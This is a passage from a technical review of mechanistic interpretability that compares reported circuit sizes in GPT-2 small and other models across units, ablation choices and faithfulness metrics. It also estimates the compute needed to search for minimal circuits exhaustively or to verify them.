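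Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLP layers in place and did not count them in either circuit. Ablating any one of the last eleven does little harm, but ablating all eleven at once changes the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. Ablating the first MLP layer alone has a similar effect. A circuit of heads and MLP layers would therefore probably need the first MLP layer and at least one of the others. If it needed all twelve, it would have 38 of 156 units, or 24%.

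### Greater-than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number from 33 to 99 is a sensible continuation. Their score is the total probability of the two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits, minus the total probability of the other two-digit numbers. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on 10,000 prompts, and would score 100% if it always chose a later year.

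They also used path patching, with copies of the prompts in which the start year ends in 01. Almost every two-digit number is greater than 01, so a unit that processes the copy no longer helps rule out years before 1732. The researchers considered all 156 units, consisting of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

MLP layers 8 to 11, numbered from 0, and one head in layer 9 have the strongest direct effect on the output. At the end of the prompt, these MLP layers cannot access the start year directly, because it appears at an earlier position. Tracing their inputs led to six more heads that bring the year to the end position. The whole circuit has four MLP layers and seven heads, or 7% of the units.

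The seven heads listed in the text are a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8, a8.h11 and a9.h1, where a7.h10 means head 10 in layer 7. The captions of two figures showing what the heads attend to and write have a7.h11 and a8.h10 in place of a7.h10 and a8.h11. The two head numbers are probably swapped in those captions, since two other figures support a7.h10, but the count is seven either way.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving it the real prompt and giving the rest of the model the 01 copy. The score was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the full model's score, but that score was 81.7%, which makes it 89.0%. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%.

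This count also leaves out units that the circuit needs. The seven heads receive their normal inputs, so all earlier units run on the real prompt. Hanna and colleagues describe a fuller circuit that starts at the input tokens and adds MLP layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. It has 18 units, or 12%, and scores 71.5%. Even this fuller circuit leaves intact the computation that determines where the original heads attend from the end of the prompt.

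Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP layer 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Patching most of these one at a time barely changes the score. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores to the possible years, and the prompt changes only how strongly the pattern is added. No single neuron can therefore compute greater-than, which needs a different cutoff for each start year. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one. Hanna and colleagues judged this from the neurons' combined contribution to the output, and did not measure how well the model does when it keeps only those neurons.

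The number of units needed also depends on the prompts. The 11-unit circuit recovers 98.8% of performance when the sentence becomes "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17". It recovers only 67.8% on a list of rising numbers that ends in an incomplete year. Adding another MLP layer and two more heads, for a total of 14 units, brings this to 90.3%.

### Removing edges one at a time

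A list of heads does not show which connections between them matter. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) therefore treated these connections, called edges, as the units of a circuit and automated the search. Each head has three inputs, for its queries, its keys and the values it copies, and every component in an earlier layer can feed all three. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges.

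Their algorithm, ACDC, makes a single pass of deletions from the output back to the input, with at most one evaluation per edge. At each unit, it goes through the incoming edges one by one:

1. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour.
2. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.
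3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, because a thousand deletions that each do slightly less than τ of damage can add up to almost 1,000τ. The threshold alone therefore does not show how faithful the final circuit is.

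ACDC also tends to miss backup components. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and then had to keep the second. This is correct if the goal is the smallest sufficient circuit, but not if the goal is a complete one.

For greater-than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand. Conmy and colleagues translated that circuit into 262 edges. The 262-edge version scores 72% on a sample of prompts where the model scores 84%, but they do not give a score for the 68 edges. The count of 262 depends partly on which connections they chose to include. The original circuit includes every earlier connection to the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of all its edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from the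 early MLP layers.

The indirect object circuit has 1,041 edges in their version, which includes the connections to and from MLP layers. On 50 sentences from a single template, its logit difference is 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. With a fairly high threshold, ACDC found a circuit with only nine attention heads, all among the original 26, which Conmy and colleagues describe as sufficient for the task. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the negative name movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

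In a third task, a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers completes the documentation of a Python function by giving the name of the next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak had already worked out a circuit for this by hand, and Conmy and colleagues translated it into 37 of the model's 1,377 edges. ACDC found a very similar circuit with 34 edges.

Neither the 37-edge circuit nor the 34-edge circuit does the task. The full model scores the right argument name above the wrong ones by an average of 0.48, but the 37-edge circuit scores it 1.6 below them and the 34-edge circuit 1.7 below. ACDC did better when it kept more edges. The right name is ahead by 0.32 in a 98-edge circuit and by 0.58 in a 258-edge circuit, which exceeds the full model's margin. ACDC can therefore closely reproduce a published circuit even when that circuit is too small to produce the behaviour under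 the same test.

### Later runs of the same tasks

More recent methods often let the analyst choose the size of the circuit. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives every head or edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. The closer the weight is to 0, the more random noise replaces the normal output of that head or edge. Training adjusts all the weights together so that as much of the model as possible carries noise while its original predictions are preserved. The analyst then chooses how many heads or edges to keep, starting with those that have the largest weights.

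Their results are therefore curves that show performance at many circuit sizes. In the greater-than task, circuits with very few edges still score above 50%, with a KL divergence below 0.15. However, when several versions of their method were compared using attention heads as the units, every circuit with fewer than about 45 heads made predictions far from the model's.

That is many more than the seven heads in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, but the two tests differ. Hanna and colleagues patched selected paths and left the inputs to their seven heads intact, while Bian and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit. KL divergence is also a stricter measure, since a circuit can put most of its probability on later years without matching the model's probability for each year.

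Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared six methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Three methods that estimate each unit's importance from gradients ranked nine or ten of fifteen heads from the published circuit among their top fifteen units. Contextual decomposition, which tracks how the relevant part of each activation passes through the model, ranked none of those heads in its top fifteen. Twelve of its choices were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had not counted. Its circuit still recovered 89% of the behaviour under one form of ablation and 100% under another.

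This might mean that GPT-2 small contains a very different circuit that is also faithful, but the test was not strict enough to show it. Seth and colleagues set the methods to remove 30% of the units, which left 371 of 528 units in a Llama model. If a similar share remained in GPT-2 small, the circuit had about 109 of 156 units, and the published heads could be among the units in the circuit that ranked outside the top fifteen. They used this setting for both tasks on six models, so the sizes of those circuits reflect the setting rather than an attempt to find the smallest circuit.

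### Two heads can solve a simplified version

The indirect object task may need far fewer heads than GPT-2 small uses for it. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on a version of the task without ordinary words. Each sequence gives two names and then repeats one of them, and the model must answer with the other name. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

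A model with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads, it solves the task perfectly. One head contributes roughly the sum of the two names, and the other contributes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. When the model adds these contributions, the wrong name cancels:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. The tiny model does not show that two heads would be enough in GPT-2 small, because a circuit there has to use existing heads, which were not trained for this task alone. The sentences given to GPT-2 small are also more varied. The tiny model was trained on all 60 sequences, so its perfect score covers only sequences it had already seen.

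### Why these sizes are upper bounds

The size of a circuit that passes a test is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that passes. The full indirect object circuit has a gap of 0.46 from the model, so the smallest circuit at that tolerance has at most 26 heads. The naive circuit has a gap of only 0.1, so it also passes at 0.46 and lowers the bound to 13 heads.

None of these studies rules out every set of 12 or fewer heads, so 13 may not be the minimum either. Wang and colleagues showed that each of their 26 heads matters once certain others are removed, but a set of half as many heads still matched the model more closely.

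An upper bound applies only to specific units, prompts, ablation and tolerance. It also covers only the units the researchers counted, so the bound of 13 heads holds only if all twelve MLP layers stay in place. The 68 edges for greater-than do not yet give a bound at any known tolerance, because they have no published faithfulness score.

In the table, faithfulness is the circuit's score compared with the whole model's on the same task. The scores are logit differences for the indirect object and docstring tasks, and probability differences for greater-than.

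| Study and circuit | Unit | Units available | Units kept | Share | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Wang and colleagues, full | attention head | 144 | 26 | 18% | 3.10 of 3.56 (87%) |
| The same circuit | head at one token position | about 2,400 | 26 | 1.1% | 3.10 of 3.56 (87%) |
| Indirect object, Wang and colleagues, naive | attention head | 144 | 13 | 9% | within 0.1 of 3.56 |
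| Indirect object, full circuit as edges, Conmy and colleagues | edge | 32,923 | 1,041 | 3.2% | 3.24 of 4.11 (79%) |
| Indirect object, ACDC, low threshold | edge | 32,923 | 443 | 1.3% | not given |
| Indirect object, ACDC, high threshold | attention head | 144 | 9 | 6% | not given |
| Greater-than, Hanna and colleagues | head or MLP layer | 156 | 11 | 7% | 72.7% of 81.7% (89%) |
| Greater-than, Hanna and colleagues, from the input tokens | head or MLP layer | 156 | 18 | 12% | 71.5% of 81.7% (88%) |
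| Greater-than, hand-made circuit as edges, Conmy and colleagues | edge | about 32,000 | 262 | 0.8% | 72% of 84% (86%) |
| Greater-than, ACDC | edge | about 32,000 | 68 | 0.2% | not given |
| Docstring, hand-made circuit as edges, Conmy and colleagues | edge | 1,377 | 37 | 2.7% | −1.6, model 0.48 |
| Docstring, ACDC, smallest | edge | 1,377 | 34 | 2.5% | −1.7, model 0.48 |
| Docstring, ACDC, middle | edge | 1,377 | 98 | 7% | 0.32, model 0.48 |
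| Docstring, ACDC, largest | edge | 1,377 | 258 | 19% | 0.58, model 0.48 |

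## How the unit and the accuracy target change the count

The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has 11 units, which is 7% of the model's attention heads and MLP layers. But four of those units are whole MLP layers, which together contain 12,288 neurons, a third of all the MLP neurons in the model, so whether the circuit is small depends on the unit used to count it.

### One network, several counts

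The table shows six ways to count the pieces of GPT-2 small. In the last column, a piece counts as a separate unit at each position in a 17-token sentence.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Number over 17 token positions |
|---|---|---|
| attention head | 144 | about 2,400 |
| head or MLP layer | 156 | about 2,700 |
| edge between heads and layers | 32,923 | about 560,000 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | about 630,000 |
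| single number that a layer reads, computes or writes | 101,376 | about 1.7 million |
| learned feature | about 1.8 million | about 30 million |

The fifth row uses the definition from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which splits heads as well as MLP layers into single numbers. The last row assumes feature dictionaries the same size as those in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

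Coarser units, such as whole attention heads, leave fewer units to search and usually fewer in the circuit, because each one groups many separate numbers. The amount of computation stays the same, but more of it happens inside units, which the search does not cover. For example, a circuit that lists MLP layer 10 as one unit leaves out how the layer's neurons combine to compute greater-than.

In their theorems, Adolfi and colleagues count neurons, each of which computes only a weighted sum and a threshold. Limiting the number of neurons therefore limits the computation, but limiting the number of heads or layers does not. For example, if each of the four layers in their clique network were treated as a unit, there would be only 16 subsets to try, but we could no longer tell from the answer whether the graph contains a clique.

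A result about coarse units, such as blocks of neurons, can still give a lower bound on the number of neurons if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding units never turns a pass into a fail. Any set of s neurons that passes lies in at most s blocks, and those blocks also pass because keeping them whole only adds neurons. So if no set of fewer than k blocks passes, no set of fewer than k neurons does. But ordinary tests are often not monotone. For example, the 13-head indirect object circuit comes within 0.1 of the model's score, while the 26-head circuit that contains it misses by 0.46, so adding heads turns a pass into a fail at a tolerance of 0.2.

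### Learned features and what they miss

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a list of neurons hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that rewrite a vector x from the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each direction v is a feature, and f measures how strongly that feature is present. On any given input, f is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for every input. The error term ε(x) is the part of x that the features don't capture.

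Marks and colleagues trained such dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and looked for the circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. They counted each feature and each error term at each token position as a unit. Fewer than 100 units recovered more than half of the model's preference for the right verb. When they used the coordinates of the original vectors as units instead, they needed about 1,500 to recover half. They measured both circuits from layer 2 onwards and left the earlier layers intact.

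Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the vector has coordinates, so the model has roughly 590,000 features compared with about 9,200 coordinates. Using features instead of coordinates therefore raises n, the number of units in the model, but lowers k, the number in the circuit. This would speed up the search overall if the algorithm's running time grew steeply only with k.

Error terms complicate the count because each one is a single unit but contains 512 numbers, as many as a layer's whole output at that position. The errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the vectors. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing them from attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Some of the model's behaviour therefore depends on coarse units that nobody has interpreted.

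The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand also explains less than the figure of 100 units might suggest. It covers sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They raised the cutoff to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 units and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Learned features may change a circuit's shape. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a method that replaces MLP layers with features that can write to several later layers. In a toy model whose mechanism was known, the method could turn a deep circuit with several steps into a sum of shallow ones. The depth of a circuit measured in the replacement may therefore differ from its depth in the original model.

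Part of the advantage of features over neurons came from what was counted as a neuron. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when the units were the activations instead of the output coordinates. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, on the same verb tasks. With a better way of ranking neurons, about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness. They counted a neuron separately at each token position and left the attention heads in place.

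The circuits look much larger when counted in edges. Starting with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. Since 200 neurons form only 19,900 pairs, their method probably kept many edges that are unnecessary for the behaviour.

### Ranking edges without testing each one

ACDC tests every edge separately, which is slow in large models. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once, using two runs of the model and one backward pass to compute gradients. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the signal between the original and corrupted prompts by the sensitivity of the model's score to that signal. This assumes that the score changes linearly with the signal, which is often inaccurate. A variant called EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

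Other methods learn which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduces one of these and applies it, using 32 H100 GPUs, to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. Circuits in large models could still have hundreds of edges after the method removed nearly all of the model's edges.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It measures size in edges even when circuits are made of other units. Keeping a head counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping one of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small head's output counts as 1/768 of that. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges and a head in the last layer has two, so two circuits with the same number of heads can have very different sizes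 in edges.

One of the benchmark's scores is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75. Ranking whole heads and layers with integrated gradients gives 0.27, and ranking edges with EAP-IG gives 0.03. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries that reached 0.02.

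Very small circuits barely affect these scores. The average covers all circuit sizes, from zero to the whole network, so circuits with under 2% of the edges can add at most 0.02 to the gap if their faithfulness is between 0 and 1. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, far more than the 68 that ACDC kept for the greater-than task.

One team in the shared task chose edges with integer linear programming, a form of exact optimisation. It uses scores that estimate each edge's effect separately, so it does not rule out a smaller faithful circuit. Separate effects can be misleading even when measured exactly. Mueller and colleagues patched every edge in the half-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5, and the resulting circuits had a gap of 0.49 on the indirect object task, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. They suggest two reasons: the slower method limited them to fewer examples, and removing edges together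 may have a different effect from removing each one alone.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues changed the network instead of the search. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

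They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

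Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

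*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied an even smaller unit, the single weight. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of the weights in Pythia-70M.

Even in weight-sparse models, the sizes of the circuits found are only upper bounds on the minimum. The pruning method often left units that did nothing, and Gao and colleagues removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely. At every target loss they tried, their learned masks found much smaller circuits than ranking units by gradients did, so sizes from gradient rankings may be well above the minimum.

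| Study and model | Unit | Units kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M | feature or error term | under 100 | more than half |
| Marks and colleagues, hand-labelled circuit | feature or error term | 86 | 0.21 |
| Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M | coordinate of a vector | about 1,500 | about half |
| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neuron at one position | about 200 | nearly 1 |
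| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | edge between neurons | about 100,000 | over 0.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, closing a string | single number | 12, with 9 edges | nearly perfect on the task |

### Reading a size off a curve

The count also depends on how closely the circuit has to match the model. ACDC's docstring circuits with 34, 98 and 258 edges are three points on a curve of score against size.

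If the circuit has to recover at least half of the model's margin for the right name, the smallest of the three that qualifies has 98 edges and recovers 67%. If it has to recover at least 90%, the smallest that qualifies has 258 edges. If it has to come within 10% of the model's margin in either direction, none of the three qualifies, because the largest has 121% of that margin.

Percentages from different studies may also have different baselines. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the model's. Marks and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, first subtract the fully ablated model's score from both. If the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, the first method gives 75% and the second gives 67%.

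Researchers also disagree about units that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues use one score that rewards circuits for doing the task well and another, the average gap, that rewards them for matching the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the average gap penalises methods for correctly finding negative units, because including these units early lowers the circuit's faithfulness and makes the gap larger.

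### How ablation changes the task

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the indirect object circuit, whose published faithfulness score is 87%. Ablating the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads outside it gave substantially higher scores. Ablating with values from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, as did ignoring token positions. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which specifies particular edges at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%.

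The accuracy score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that this second method raised the scores on the real circuit too. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on many of them.

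The choice of ablation can change which circuit is smallest. One example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program that reports what fraction of the letters so far are x, so researchers know exactly how it works. One of its edges carries only token positions to an attention head. Token positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric.

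Setting removed units to zero can make circuits smaller than setting them to their averages. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the work on weight-sparse models, circuits for matching "he" or "she" to a name had about 10 units with zeros and about 100 with averages. The replication also confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but it gave several reasons to doubt that the circuits show how the models work.

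One test used a nonsense task where the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, though the model had no reason to have learned the task. In another test, the author repeated a search 100 times from different random starting points, using prompts whose two names had opposite genders. The search reached the target loss in 77 runs. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

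Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model computes its final scores, may be part of the explanation. Ablating most of the network shrinks the vector, so this step magnifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger.

An exact algorithm would have the same problem, because it would return the smallest circuit that passes the test, even if that circuit passes by accident and the model never uses it. One reader of the replication suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside units, so that a circuit cannot pass because of one convenient combination of ablations. This resembles the monotone test of Hadad and colleagues, in which the outside units can take any values.

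The tested circuit may also be larger than the reported one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing circuits made of edges. The stricter test keeps only the selected edges. The looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any unit with at least one selected edge, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Counting only the selected edges therefore understates the size of the circuit that achieved the looser test's score.

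Makou and colleagues also found that a task can have more than one circuit. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, varying how common the tokens were. Rarer tokens gave systematically larger circuits, but the extra edges did not reflect a different computation. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

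### Can larger units make any circuit small?

If the whole network counts as one unit, every behaviour has a circuit of size one, so a small count cannot by itself establish that a mechanism is simple. Counts that use units of intermediate size are less arbitrary, because a coarse circuit is still a claim about the network that can turn out to be wrong.

The greater-than circuit correctly predicted which components would matter for a reworded sentence about a war, but it did so less well for a list of rising numbers. Seth and colleagues provide tools that use circuits of heads and layers to prune, compress or edit a model. These changes can be tested directly.

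Grouping smaller units can also be useful. Arora and colleagues asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They sorted 23 of these into six groups by descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role.

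Other predictions require more detail than a list of heads provides. One circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in the weight-sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

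Fine units can also help with editing a model. Marks and colleagues took a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. Removing the features that a person judged irrelevant raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 24% to 76%. Removing neurons instead raised it to only 42%.

An exact search over heads and layers could therefore answer a useful question, such as whether any smaller set of them passes a particular test. Finding a small set would not show that the behaviour has a simple mechanism, because a single MLP layer in the set could contain thousands of neurons that all contribute.

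## Whether the reported sizes are within reach of exact algorithms

Whether an exact search over a model's heads or edges is feasible depends on how many evaluations it needs and how long each one takes. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and a run uses each weight for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A 20-token prompt therefore takes about 2 × 124 million × 20 ≈ 5 × 10^9 operations, and an evaluation on 100 prompts takes about 5 × 10^11. An AI accelerator chip can sustain about 10^14 operations a second, or about 200 evaluations a second. The earlier examples allowed a full second for each evaluation, which leaves room for slower code.

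A budget of 10^12 evaluations would take one accelerator about 160 years, or 1,000 accelerators about two months. This limit is generous, since few people would use that much compute on one behaviour of a small model from 2019. The table shows the largest sizes that fit within this budget and within one ten times larger.

| Exhaustive search | Largest size with 10^12 evaluations | Largest size with 10^13 evaluations |
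|---|---|---|
| every subset of a given set of units | 39 units | 43 units |
| every set of k heads among 144 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
| every set of k edges among 32,923 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
| every set of k features among 1.8 million | k = 1 | k = 2 |

The first row follows because 2^39 is about 5.5 × 10^11 and 2^40 is just over 10^12. There are 2.2 × 10^11 sets of seven heads and 3.8 × 10^12 sets of eight. There are 5.4 × 10^8 pairs of edges and 5.9 × 10^12 triples. More hardware barely changes any of these limits.

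### Searching from scratch

The published circuits are well above the size limits for searching a whole model. The next table gives the number of sets of the same size as each circuit and the time 1,000 accelerators would take to test them all.

| Circuit | Sets of that size | Time on 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| indirect object, 26 of 144 heads | 3 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^15 years |
| indirect object, 13 of 144 heads | 1 × 10^18 | 170,000 years |
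| indirect object, 9 of 144 heads, found by ACDC | 6 × 10^13 | 9 years |
| greater-than, 11 of 156 heads and MLP layers | 2 × 10^16 | 3,700 years |
| greater-than, 68 of about 32,000 edges, found by ACDC | 10^210 | 10^197 years |

Proving that a circuit is the smallest takes slightly less work than the table suggests, because it only requires ruling out the smaller sets. To show that 13 heads is the minimum for the indirect object task, a search would have to test every set of 12 or fewer heads. There are about 1.1 × 10^17 of these, still 100,000 times the budget.

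ACDC needs far fewer evaluations because it tests each edge only once, which takes under three minutes at 200 evaluations a second. But it guarantees nothing about the size of the circuit it finds. The result can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges, as Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment.

If any combination of sets could pass the test, an exact algorithm that learns about the model only through evaluations cannot avoid the large counts. Each evaluation then shows only whether one set passes, and a set the algorithm skips might be the only one that does.

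This difficulty remains even if the test is monotone, meaning that adding units never turns a pass into a fail. Suppose every set of 13 heads passes and every set of 12 the algorithm has tried fails. An untried set of 12 could still pass without contradicting these results, so the algorithm has to try all 10^17 sets of 12. To try fewer, it has to use some further regularity in the model or reason from the weights instead of just running the model.

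### Checking a circuit already found

Checking a known circuit takes much less computation than finding one, because the number of evaluations depends on the size of the circuit, not the model. The most demanding check in the indirect object study is the completeness test, which compares the circuit and the model after removing each subset of the circuit from both. Wang and colleagues called the full test "computationally intractable given the size of our circuit" and tried only a sample of subsets.

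However, 26 heads have only 2^26 subsets, about 67 million. Testing one subset takes a run of the circuit and a run of the model on each prompt. With 100 prompts, the total is

67 million × 2 × 100 × 5 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^19 operations.

One accelerator sustaining 10^14 operations a second would finish in just under eight days. A hundred prompts give only a rough average, but rerunning the 10,000 subsets with the largest gaps on 10,000 prompts each would take another three hours. The test is a lot of computing for a small research team, but a modest cluster could easily run it.

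Testing every subset would not have changed the conclusion that this circuit is incomplete. One bad subset is enough to show that, and the greedy search of Wang and colleagues had already found gaps of up to 3.09. A simple greedy search that tries every remaining head at each step needs at most 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 comparisons. Exhaustive testing is worth the extra computation when the greedy search finds no bad subset, since only an exhaustive test can then establish that none exists. For a circuit that has already failed, it would show how large the worst gap is and how many subsets have large gaps.

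Random sampling is a poor substitute for an exact check. Wang and colleagues drew ten subsets uniformly at random and found only small gaps. At the 95% confidence level, ten draws without a failure are compatible with failures in up to about a quarter of all subsets. Uniform sampling also tends to pick large removals. A typical draw removes about 13 of the 26 heads, and only about one subset in 800 has five or fewer.

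Exhaustive testing is feasible if it is limited to removing a few heads at a time. There are 83,682 ways to remove at most five of the 26 heads, and testing them all takes about fourteen minutes on one accelerator.

Half of the runs in the full test would score every circuit made from the published circuit's 26 heads, so they would also show the smallest one that stays within a chosen distance of the model. These runs would take about four days. The naive circuit of 13 heads is one of these circuits, and it stays within that distance. If eight or ten of the 26 heads also came close enough, the upper bound of 13 would fall.

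The greater-than circuit is easier still. Its 11 units have 2,048 subsets, so a full completeness test takes about 20 seconds. The fuller version of the circuit, which starts at the input tokens, has 18 units, and the same test takes about 45 minutes.

A full completeness test is infeasible when the circuit is counted in edges. The 68 edges that ACDC kept have 3 × 10^20 subsets, and testing them all would take one accelerator about 90 billion years. Since each subset needs two evaluations, the budget of 10^12 evaluations allows a full test of at most 38 units. ACDC's 34-edge docstring circuit is small enough, but it does not perform its task, and the 98-edge version that does is far too large. A partial test of the 68 edges is feasible, since testing all of the roughly 870,000 ways to remove up to four of them would take two and a half hours.

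These figures illustrate the robustness theorem, with the circuit itself as the set H. The test adds only a second run, with everything outside the circuit ablated. Because a larger model adds no subsets to check, the full test for a 26-unit circuit would take only about 65 times as long in a model with eight billion weights as in GPT-2 small, or roughly five days on 100 accelerators.

### What the hardness theorem says about 26 units

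The theorem that rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding small circuits describes how running time must grow as circuits get larger, so it does not show that a circuit of 26 units is hard to find.

The clique reduction behind the theorem also produces easy problems at this size. It turns a clique of k vertices into a circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A 6-clique becomes a circuit of 23 neurons and a 7-clique becomes one of 30, so a circuit of 26 neurons can encode at most a 6-clique, and a circuit of 11 can encode only a triangle.

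Finding a 6-clique is easy even in a large graph. Suppose the constructed network has 36,864 neurons, as many as all the MLP layers of GPT-2 small combined. The graph then has fewer than 36,864 edges, so it contains at most about 12 billion groups of five vertices that are all joined to one another. A program that builds cliques one vertex at a time could check in minutes whether any of these groups can be extended to six. Testing every possible circuit of 23 neurons without any knowledge of the graph would instead take about 10^76 evaluations.

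So the construction gives no reason to think that circuits of this size are hard to find, but it gives no method for finding them in a real model either. The fast search works because the network was built from a graph and its structure is known. A trained network might be harder to search for reasons that don't arise in the construction.

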